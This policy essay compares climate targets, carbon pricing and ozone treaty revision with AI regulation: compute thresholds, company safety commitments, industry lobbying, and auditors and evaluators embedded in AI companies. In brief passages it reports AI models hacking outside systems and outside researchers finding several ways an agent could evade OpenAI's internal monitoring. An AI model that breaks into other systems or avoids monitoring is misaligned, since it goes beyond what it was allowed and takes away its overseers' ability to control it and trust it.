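The International Court of Justice held that the temperature goal is addressed to the members of the Paris Agreement as a whole, so no single country has to meet it alone. Each country must write a national pledge, renew it every five years and take steps to achieve it. A country that submits no pledge breaks the law. The court also ruled that a country may not pledge whatever it likes, because each pledge should go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition".

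Dividing the budget between countries is a question of fairness, not physics. Equal shares of 130 billion tonnes would give each person alive about 16 tonnes. An average American emits about 14 tonnes a year from fossil fuels and would use up that share in little more than a year, while an average Indian, at just over 2 tonnes, would take about seven. If governments divided the budget in proportion to current emissions, both countries' shares would last three years. Courts that set national limits, as the Dutch Supreme Court did, have had to accept someone's judgment about what is fair.

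### Pricing a tonne of carbon dioxide

The social cost of carbon is a dollar estimate of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, as the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* explains. An agency can use it to decide how strict a rule should be. If the damage is $50 a tonne, a rule that prevents emissions at $30 a tonne is worthwhile and one that costs $80 a tonne is not.

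To calculate it, economists run an integrated assessment model twice, adding a small amount of carbon dioxide the second time. The model gives the extra damage in each later year. They then discount that damage, because a dollar invested today will be worth more in the future:

value today = future loss ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Much of the damage comes so late that the choice of rate can matter more than the climate science. This is what a $1,000 loss a century from now is worth today:

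| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 7% | $1 |
| 3% | $52 |
| 2% | $138 |

At 7 percent, a government should spend no more than about a dollar to prevent the loss. Economists often build the rate from separate parts:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the growth in consumption per person, η reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people, and δ is how much less a person's welfare counts simply because they live later. Suppose g is 2 percent and η is 1. Setting δ at 1 percent then gives a discount rate of 3 percent. Counting all generations equally means setting δ at zero, which lowers the rate to 2 percent and makes the loss in the table 2.7 times as large. The choice of δ is an ethical one that no measurement can settle.

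### How the American figure changed

American agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards because officials had given no value to the carbon dioxide emissions the standards would prevent. The court accepted that estimates varied but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero". The Obama administration then formed a group of agencies to agree on a common figure.

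| Date | President | Dollars per tonne | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | About 21 | Worldwide damage, 3% discount rate |
| 2016 | Obama | About 42 | Same approach, updated models |
| 2017–2020 | Trump | About 1 to 7 | Damage within the US only, rates of 7% and 3% |
| 2021 | Biden | 51 | Return to the Obama approach |
| 2023 | Biden | 190 | New models, 2% discount rate |
| 2025 | Trump | None | Agencies told to stop using it |

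These figures use dollars of different years and refer to emissions in different years, so small differences between them mean little. But the rise from $7 to $51 in a few months happened because one administration counted only damage to Americans and the next counted damage to everybody, not because of anything to do with the climate. The EPA's 2023 estimate still depended heavily on the discount rate. It was $340 at a rate of 1.5 percent, $190 at 2 percent and $120 at 2.5 percent.

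A rule that cost $100 for each tonne it prevented would have failed the test in 2021 and passed it in 2023. Friedman reported in the *New York Times* that the Biden administration used the social cost of carbon to tighten limits on cars, power plants, factories and refineries, which made the figure an obvious target for opponents of those rules.

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that maintained the figure. That May, the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) ended the policy of keeping one federal estimate. Agencies may put a price on climate damage only where it is "plainly required" by statute (Chemnick, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, 2025). The memo predicted "few to none" of these cases (Argus Media, *White House ends use of carbon cost*, 2025). In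 November the Federal Transit Administration also stopped using the figure to help allocate billions of dollars in grants, a practice that dates to 2013 (Bloomberg Law, *Carbon Costs Left Off Requirements for Federal Transit Grants*, 2025).

In his order, the president criticised the figure as politicised, scientifically poor and without any basis in legislation. The last criticism is correct. Congress had never enacted a value or a method, so each president could easily remove or replace the previous one's. But an agency that leaves climate damage out of its calculations in effect sets the price at zero, the one value the court had ruled out in 2008.

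Britain avoided much of this dispute in 2009 by basing the value of a tonne of emissions on the cost of meeting its legal targets. Officials still need projections of technology and fuel prices, but they no longer have to estimate damage centuries ahead.

### Pindyck's critique

The economist Robert Pindyck supports a price on carbon but thinks the models used to calculate it are "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he argued that modellers can get almost any result by choosing the discount rate, and that nobody knows the climate sensitivity well enough. His most serious criticism was that modellers simply make up the damage function, the equation that estimates the income lost to warming.

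William Nordhaus's 2016 model sets the loss from warming at 0.236 percent of world income multiplied by the square of the warming in degrees Celsius, which gives 2.1 percent at 3°C and 8.5 percent at 6°C. Economists have some evidence about the effects of small changes in temperature, but nobody has observed a modern economy in a world 6°C warmer. Squaring the warming is a convenient assumption, and the model would give a very different answer if damage rose faster at high temperatures. Pindyck thought that catastrophic outcomes like these were the main reason to act and that the models provided almost no information about them.

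Defenders of the models reply that the models' assumptions are at least visible, and that a rough price is better than none. Pindyck agreed with the second point, and in 2019 he published an alternative based on a survey of experts, who estimated the probability of very large economic losses and the emission cuts needed to prevent them. The survey implied a price of $200 a tonne or more, or $80 to $100 when he left out extreme answers and used only the most confident experts. That range is hardly narrower than the models', but it is openly based on opinion.

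### The retracted damage study

Economists have tried to replace invented damage functions with evidence. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used four decades of data from about 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect growth. According to Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025), they projected that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049, and the paper had been cited 168 times.

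The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum for central banks and financial supervisors, based new damage estimates on the study, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. Supervisors use scenarios based on such estimates to test whether banks could withstand losses from climate change.

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the study. Data for 1995 to 1999 from Uzbekistan, which produces about 0.1 percent of the world's output, had skewed the results. The projected loss in world output in 2100 was 62 percent with Uzbekistan included and 23 percent without it, according to Woodward and Ballard (2025), in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*.

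Kotz and colleagues told Retraction Watch that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". They had already released a revised analysis, but *Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction. The researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and said they would resubmit it, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, wrote that the journal had first learned of the flaws more than 18 months before the retraction. If so, the journal knew about them before the central banks' network adopted the figures.

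Losing 23 percent of output would still be a disaster, but the correction showed how risky it is to base an official number on one new study, even from a leading journal. The banks' network could have asked how much the result changed when each country was left out in turn, a routine check that would have exposed the problem. The retraction did not affect the 1.5°C goal, because governments had never derived it from an estimate of lost output.

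### Thresholds of training compute

Legislators regulating AI needed a number that a company could check before it built a model, and most chose training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. That developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold also used in a 2023 American executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

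A developer can estimate the compute for a typical language model from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

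6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's, so the EU presumes the model is dangerous enough to warrant extra duties, while California's law does not cover it.

Neither number comes from a calculation of harm. The EU's threshold was slightly below the estimated compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when legislators settled on the figure in 2023, and 10²⁶ was more than any model known at that time had used. Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four that would ban training above a fixed amount, with ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If training compute doubles every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports it has for the largest models, that thousandfold gap equals about five years of growth.

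### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

A fixed threshold gradually covers the wrong models. At that rate of growth, compute increases tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold set to cover only the few largest models soon covers many ordinary ones. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, a rate within the range in the *International AI Safety Report*. A dangerous ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at first would take about 10²⁴ two years later, so a model could have that ability without falling under the EU's presumption.

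Developers can also add capability without a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways to do this, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones and letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The thresholds don't count computing done after training, even though newer models depend on it heavily.

The same amount of compute can also indicate different levels of risk in different kinds of model. A model trained on genetic sequences may be dangerous at a scale that would be trivial for a chatbot, so the 2023 American order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that compute also doesn't reflect how a company distributes a model or how people use it.

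They still consider compute thresholds useful as a first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. A regulator can measure compute fairly well and estimate it before training starts. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and they carry them out once or twice a year. The rule therefore leaves most developers alone. This argument is convincing for cheap duties such as testing and reporting, because a harmless model caught by mistake costs its developer little. It is much weaker for a ban, which could stop useful work while missing a smaller and more dangerous model.

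*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports a compute limit that could halt training, but would adjust it over time using capability tests. A regulator whose tests are good enough to adjust the limit could also use them to decide what a developer has to do.

### If-then commitments

Leading developers have adopted rules of that kind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all define capability thresholds that trigger stronger protections, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Each is a set of if-then commitments. In a simple case, a company might commit that if tests show a model substantially helps novices make a known biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has blocked that help and secured the model's weights against theft.

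People who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment to act on a signal. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the rule to cost almost nothing, and someone who expects it next year wants the protections ready. In the earlier $5 billion example, a government that makes this commitment pays only if the danger turns out to be real. But like any plan to wait, this works only if the signal comes in time to act.

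A developer is more likely to get its warning early enough if it sets the trigger well below the dangerous level. Suppose the relevant ability grows as fast as METR's time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months. If the developer tests every six months, the ability can triple between tests. If the protections then take a year to build, the ability can grow another tenfold. The developer would have to set the trigger at about a thirtieth of the dangerous level or prepare the protections in advance. Time horizons do not measure skill with pathogens, so the real margin could be quite different. But a developer that has not estimated the margin has no reason to think its warning will come early enough.

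The phrase "substantially helps" leaves the company to judge its own product. A better commitment would specify the trial result that counts, for example novices with the model completing at least twice as many laboratory steps as novices without it. It would also specify who runs the trial and what happens if the result is unclear.

Knutti and colleagues' criteria for a good climate target make it easier to compare the options for AI.

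| Criterion | Global temperature | Training compute | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to the harm | Closely, with exceptions such as ocean acidification | Loosely, and the link keeps changing | More closely, but harm also depends on attackers and defences |
| Measurable | Yes, with records since about 1850 | Yes, from the chips used and their running time | Partly, since results depend on the test |
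| Under human control | Yes, through emissions | Yes, directly | Partly, since developers cannot fully predict what a model will learn |
| Easy to explain | One number | One number | A list of abilities |

Compute meets the practical criteria, but capability is more closely related to the harm, so it makes sense to use compute to decide which models to test and capability to decide what protections they need.

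Companies can rewrite their own commitments. California's SB 53 reduces that freedom by requiring large developers to publish and follow safety plans. This resembles the Paris Agreement, in which each country must have a pledge but writes its own. However, each new Paris pledge is supposed to be more ambitious than the last, while SB 53 lets a company lower its standards if it publishes the change and its reasons.

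### Why AI has no carbon budget

Governments can add up everyone's emissions and compare the total with a carbon budget because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. Some proposals would cap training compute worldwide, but total compute does not indicate total danger in the same way. Ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each use as much compute as one trained with 10²⁶, yet the single model might have a dangerous ability that all ten lack. Developers could also use the same amount of compute for weather forecasting and add almost no danger.

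AI also has no stable slope like the 0.45°C in the carbon calculation. That figure is uncertain, but it reflects physics that will be the same in 2050. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a compute cap left unchanged for two years would in effect allow nine times as much training.

AI regulation lacks an equivalent of the temperature goal, which governments could supply. Climate negotiators first decided how much warming to accept, and scientists then worked out how many tonnes of emissions that allowed. AI legislators started with a compute threshold in FLOP, and neither the EU nor California has said how much risk its threshold is meant to allow. Aviation regulators do state a risk goal, requiring that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be expected less than once in a billion flying hours, and engineers design each part to meet that standard.

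A legislature could similarly set a limit on the yearly probability of an AI-assisted attack that kills, say, more than 1,000 people. Scientists would then estimate which AI capabilities would push the risk above that limit, and in whose hands. Their first estimates would be poor, since nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack. But as evidence improved, regulators could adjust the capability threshold without reopening the argument about how much risk the public should bear.

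## When the regulated companies hold the evidence

Universities and public research institutes build most of the leading climate models. CMIP archives the results, so a sceptic can download them and check whether one model differs from the rest. A few companies own the most capable AI models and hold most of the records of how they trained the models and what the models did in tests. If a government bases a rule on a capability forecast, much of its evidence has to come from the companies the rule would bind.

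Climate science offers one well-documented case of a regulated company with its own projections.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

In 2015 journalists published internal memos showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had warned executives about global warming since the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), tested how accurate those warnings were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of these, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

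Supran and colleagues digitised the old graphs and applied the two checks that Hausfather and colleagues had used on public projections. Ten of the 16 projections (63 percent) were consistent with the warming that followed, and 12 were consistent once the researchers accounted for differences in forcing. Some of the projections were high and low variants from a single graph. When each graph or table is counted once, 10 of 12 (83 percent) passed the first check and nine passed the second.

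The company knew about as much as anyone else. On average its scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections. But their earliest projection, from a 1977 briefing, did worse than an assumption of no warming, and some later ones passed partly because they covered short periods, in which natural variability makes the margins of error wide.

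Its public statements were different:

| Subject | What company scientists wrote | What the company said in public |
|---|---|---|
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years (11 documents, 1979–1985) | In 2004, that uncertainties still limited any objective measure of the human role |
| Whether models are useful | A 1982 projection implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million than at 450 | In 2015, that nobody really knew the difference because "the models simply are not that good" |
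| A coming ice age | Unlikely, because carbon dioxide would produce a "super-interglacial" (1977) | In 2001, that people had worried about global cooling in the 1970s |
| The carbon budget for 2°C | 251 to 716 billion tonnes of carbon between 2015 and 2100 (five studies, 1982–2005) | No known warning to investors |

The 1982 figure agrees well with later science. Under the textbook approximation given earlier, 1.3°C of warming between those two concentrations corresponds to a climate sensitivity of about 3.1°C. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C.

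ExxonMobil has replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It says its understanding developed alongside that of other scientists, and that critics have recast honest internal discussions as a disinformation campaign. It also cites a 2019 New York judgment that cleared it of misleading investors, but that case concerned how the company accounted for the cost of future climate rules, and the judge wrote that it was not a climate change case. The company's claim that it did not hide its research is better supported, since five of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers. But this makes its public statements harder to explain, because executives were calling the science unreliable while their own staff were contributing to it.

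Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, as their article discloses. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work, according to the article's catalogue entry at the University of Miami. The researchers' sources and method are public, so a critic can repeat the calculation.

### How doubt works against a projection

A 1988 Exxon memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Exxon's scientists reported to management that the average projected warming was uncertain by about 21 percent either way, close to the 16 percent in academic work. That range excluded zero warming. The company presented its scientists' uncertainty about how much the world would warm as uncertainty about whether people were warming it.

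Doubt of this kind is especially effective against a projection, because only the harm itself can finally confirm it. Suppose the climate warms by 0.2°C per decade, and natural variability has a standard deviation of 0.15°C. If a government acts when the warming exceeds two standard deviations, it waits 15 years and accepts 0.3°C of warming. If a lobbyist persuades it to wait for five standard deviations, it waits more than 37 years and accepts 0.75°C. The lobbyist can achieve this without disputing the physics or offering a rival projection, simply by asking for more certainty, which sounds like scientific caution.

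A doubter can also choose the weakest part of a large body of evidence and treat it as the whole, as the US Energy Department's 2025 working group did with the RCP8.5 scenario. Governments still need critics, and many doubts are sincere and correct. One useful test is whether critics will say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Another is whether a company tells regulators the same thing it tells its own planners. Nobody could apply that second test to Exxon until its memos became public.

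The Exxon campaign worked even though academic scientists had similar models and published similar results. The company's models were also simple enough for a small team to run in 1982. An AI company that played down a danger could do more damage, because outsiders would have no equivalent model.

There are already signs of the same gap between private and public knowledge in AI. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

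### Companies that warn about their own products

But unlike Exxon's leaders, several leaders of AI companies warn in public that their products may become dangerous, and some ask for rules. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, which leaked that September, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning also protects the company, since disclosing a risk to investors makes a company harder to sue if the risk comes true. Still, ExxonMobil gave its investors no comparable warning about the carbon budget.

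Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues largely from the speed of progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now produce most of the leading developers' code. That is relevant evidence, but only the companies can measure how much of their code the models write. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for the industry to slow down. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him.

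In November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five elements of a law for the most advanced models:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
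3. Independent evaluators would work inside every leading company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic's CEO rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers.

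### Sincere warning or regulatory capture?

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Strictly, the term describes an agency that serves the industry it is supposed to regulate, but Sacks uses it for a company that seeks rules its competitors will find harder to meet.

The economics behind the charge are sound. If testing and assessments cost $20 million a year, they take 0.04 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20 percent at one with $100 million. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. The suspicion extends beyond the right. Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it, as he writes in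 *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*.

Several facts fit the sincere reading better. The plan would place the heaviest duties on the leading companies, including Anthropic, and would let the government block Anthropic's models. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on more capable successors. Stanton reports that the company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Both steps slow it relative to rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of the signatories see models and test results that outsiders do not. Some own shares in their employers, so their interests are mixed, but a junior engineer has little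 to gain from a lobbying strategy that slows the company.

None of this evidence is decisive. A company that expects a large reward from the right law loses little by delaying two months, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the reason. The 14-day wait is also short. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow by about 9 percent in 14 days, compared with roughly 46 to 77 percent in the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested for a legal waiting period. A company that will accept a long wait only if its rivals must do the same may be worried about safety, market share, or both.

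*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's delay shows that he is partly right. But a company that slows down alone does little to reduce a danger that comes from the least careful company. If six companies each independently have a 95 percent chance of keeping to a voluntary standard, the chance that all six do is only 74 percent. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break antitrust law, and only the government can remove that obstacle.

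Both readings can be true. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, spent years questioning the evidence that its products damaged the ozone layer. In 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes, it came out in favour of international limits. The limits served DuPont's interests, and the ozone layer was also in danger. A legislator therefore learns little about the size of a risk by guessing at Amodei's motives, and more by examining his proposals one at a time. A rule that opens a company's tests to inspection is hard to use against competitors. A crackdown on distillation directly protects the leading companies' revenue, so it needs independent evidence that distilled models are dangerous.

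Companies can also capture a government that decides not to regulate. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Sacks holds that developers are responsible for making their technology safe, and told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) writes that Amodei's plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, so if he is trying to capture the government, he has not yet succeeded.

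### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. In the one-page document, the companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Auditors are to check whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies will try to stop their systems from hacking into other systems. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

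The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the first deadlines, set at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

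Dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone will be able to ask in January which companies have hired an auditor. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, much as banks paid the agencies that gave top ratings to their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A company could also meet every deadline without publishing what its auditor finds, because the milestones cover only hiring, standards and board reviews.

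### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

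Some evidence suggests that such access works. Earlier in the autumn, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, reported on three weeks of testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. Outsiders could not have learned this from a published safety plan. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

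Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners are public officials with legal powers, while METR's staff are there by invitation. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to write a harsh report. Redactions are a smaller problem if each report shows where the company removed something and the evaluators can say whether the removal changes their conclusion. METR also works inside both companies and produces the best-known measurements of AI progress, so anything its methods miss could weaken all three sources of evidence.

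### Which remedy would let an outsider repeat a forecast?

An embedded evaluator can confirm that a company's figures are genuine, but everyone else has to trust the evaluator unless they can repeat the forecast themselves. Supran and colleagues could repeat Exxon's projections because the company's documents contained the assumed carbon dioxide levels as well as the projected temperatures. To repeat a forecast of AI capabilities, an outsider would need the inputs to each model, such as training compute, and its score on every task. They would also need the tasks themselves and the method used to predict future scores from past ones.

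| Remedy | Who sees the evidence | Could a second outsider repeat the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the accord | A firm the company hires | No |
| Embedded evaluators | A few approved specialists | No, but they can confirm the figures behind it |
| Disclosure laws | The public | Only if the laws cover inputs and full test results |
| Publicly funded testing | A public body, then everyone | Yes, if the body publishes its tasks, scores and method |

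California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Officials can learn from an incident report that a forecast of harm was too low or too high, but not why capability is growing. Legislators would have to require companies to report training inputs for officials to learn that. Much still depends on how officials apply the laws, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

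Companies will object that training inputs are trade secrets, but they could report rounded figures after a delay. If a company rounds its training compute to the nearest power of two, the published figure is off by a factor of at most 1.4. With compute doubling every six months, that is like misdating a model by at most three months, which would hardly affect a forecast several years ahead.

Public testing would come closest to what CMIP does for climate models. A public laboratory would give every leading model the same tasks under the same conditions and publish the scores for each task. Developers might train on published tasks, so the laboratory could retire a third of them each year and release only those. Tasks about biological weapons would have to stay secret, so outsiders would still have to trust the laboratory on the most dangerous capabilities. The laboratory would also need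 access to models that companies use only internally, since the strongest model may never be released to the public.

American officials already see some models before release. A federal order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but Fortune (2026) reports that the administration described the arrangement as a voluntary collaboration. Amodei's second principle would make testing compulsory, and would do more than any other part of his plan to let people check the rest of it.

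An administration that wanted a particular answer could replace a government laboratory's staff or withhold its results. Climate science has some protection against this because research centres in many countries run their own models, and none can change another's results. For similar protection, AI testing would need at least two or three laboratories under different governments, each with legal access to the models and free to publish when it disagreed with the others.

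## Revising a rule, and judging it when the harm does not appear

Suppose a legislature adopts a rule because tests suggest that AI will soon help novices make biological weapons. Ten years later, no novice has made one with AI's help. The rule may have prevented an attack, or perhaps nobody would have attempted one anyway. By then, forecasters will have revised the projection behind the rule many times, and opponents can present each revision as proof that the original was wrong. Governments' most extensive experience with both problems comes from protecting the ozone layer.

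### A treaty before the ozone hole

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one CFC molecule can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in 1974.

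Estimates of the eventual damage then swung widely. The figures below come from Jacobs (1980), *New assessments of ozone depletion*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986).

| Date | Who made the estimate | Projected loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland | 20–30% |
| 1976 | US National Research Council | 7.5% |
| About 1980 | US National Research Council | 16.5% |
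| 1984 | Widely accepted figure | 2–4% |
| 1985 | EPA, if CFC production grew 2.5% a year | 26% by 2075 |
| 1985 | EPA, if CFC production grew 4.5% a year | Up to 60% by about 2050 |
| 1986 | NASA draft, if emissions stayed at the 1980 rate | 4.9–9.4% |

Some of the changes came from better measurements of the roughly 240 chemical reactions involved. Others came from different assumptions about how much CFC the world would produce, which explains much of the gap between the EPA and NASA figures. Few people separated the two causes. Rowland said the CFC industry "jumped all over those low numbers", and UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40* reports that doubters used the changes to question the whole theory.

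Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985). The accepted estimate of future ozone loss had recently been at its lowest. The United States wanted an immediate ban on CFCs in spray cans, but delegates agreed only to study the problem, disclose how much CFC their countries produced and meet again in 1987. Two months later, British scientists reported in *Nature* an ozone hole that no model had projected. They found that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s.

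In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, gave the US Senate two reasons why the ozone hole was such a surprise. First, chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled with no visible effect on ozone, which then collapsed once chlorine passed about two parts per billion. Second, American and Japanese satellites missed the collapse because their computers automatically rejected readings far below the models' predictions. Decades without measurable harm were poor evidence of safety, and the monitoring depended on the models it should have tested.

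When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. Benedick says most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause. Ellsaesser (1997), in *Why the U.S. Should Withdraw from the Montreal Protocol*, argues that people took the hole as confirmation of the theory and that it was instrumental in the treaty's ratification. Both accounts can be true, since the hole could alarm politicians before scientists had explained it.

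### Building revision into the treaty

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Article 6 also required governments to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment.

The panels mattered more because governments could act on their findings quickly. Governments try to agree on new limits by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every member, usually six months after official notice, and no parliament has to ratify them. Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it.

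Governments soon used this power. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the damage. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals has grown from 8 to more than 90 and now includes hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs without harming ozone but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

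The treaty also lets governments permit production for uses they agree are essential, and developing countries may use small amounts of some chemicals after 2030 to service existing refrigerators. The reviews continue almost four decades later. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the latest full report.

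### Modelling the world without the treaty

The large ozone losses that the EPA projected never came, but that outcome alone does not show that the danger was exaggerated. Ellsaesser, writing ten years after the Protocol, pointed out that scientists had failed to predict the ozone hole and quoted Benedick's own phrase about "unproved future dangers". He was right about the failed prediction, but the models had erred by projecting too little damage, so their error is a poor reason to remove the limits.

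Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world that never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals. They assumed that production grew by 3 percent a year and let the model's chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another. Compared with 1980, the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes in summer.

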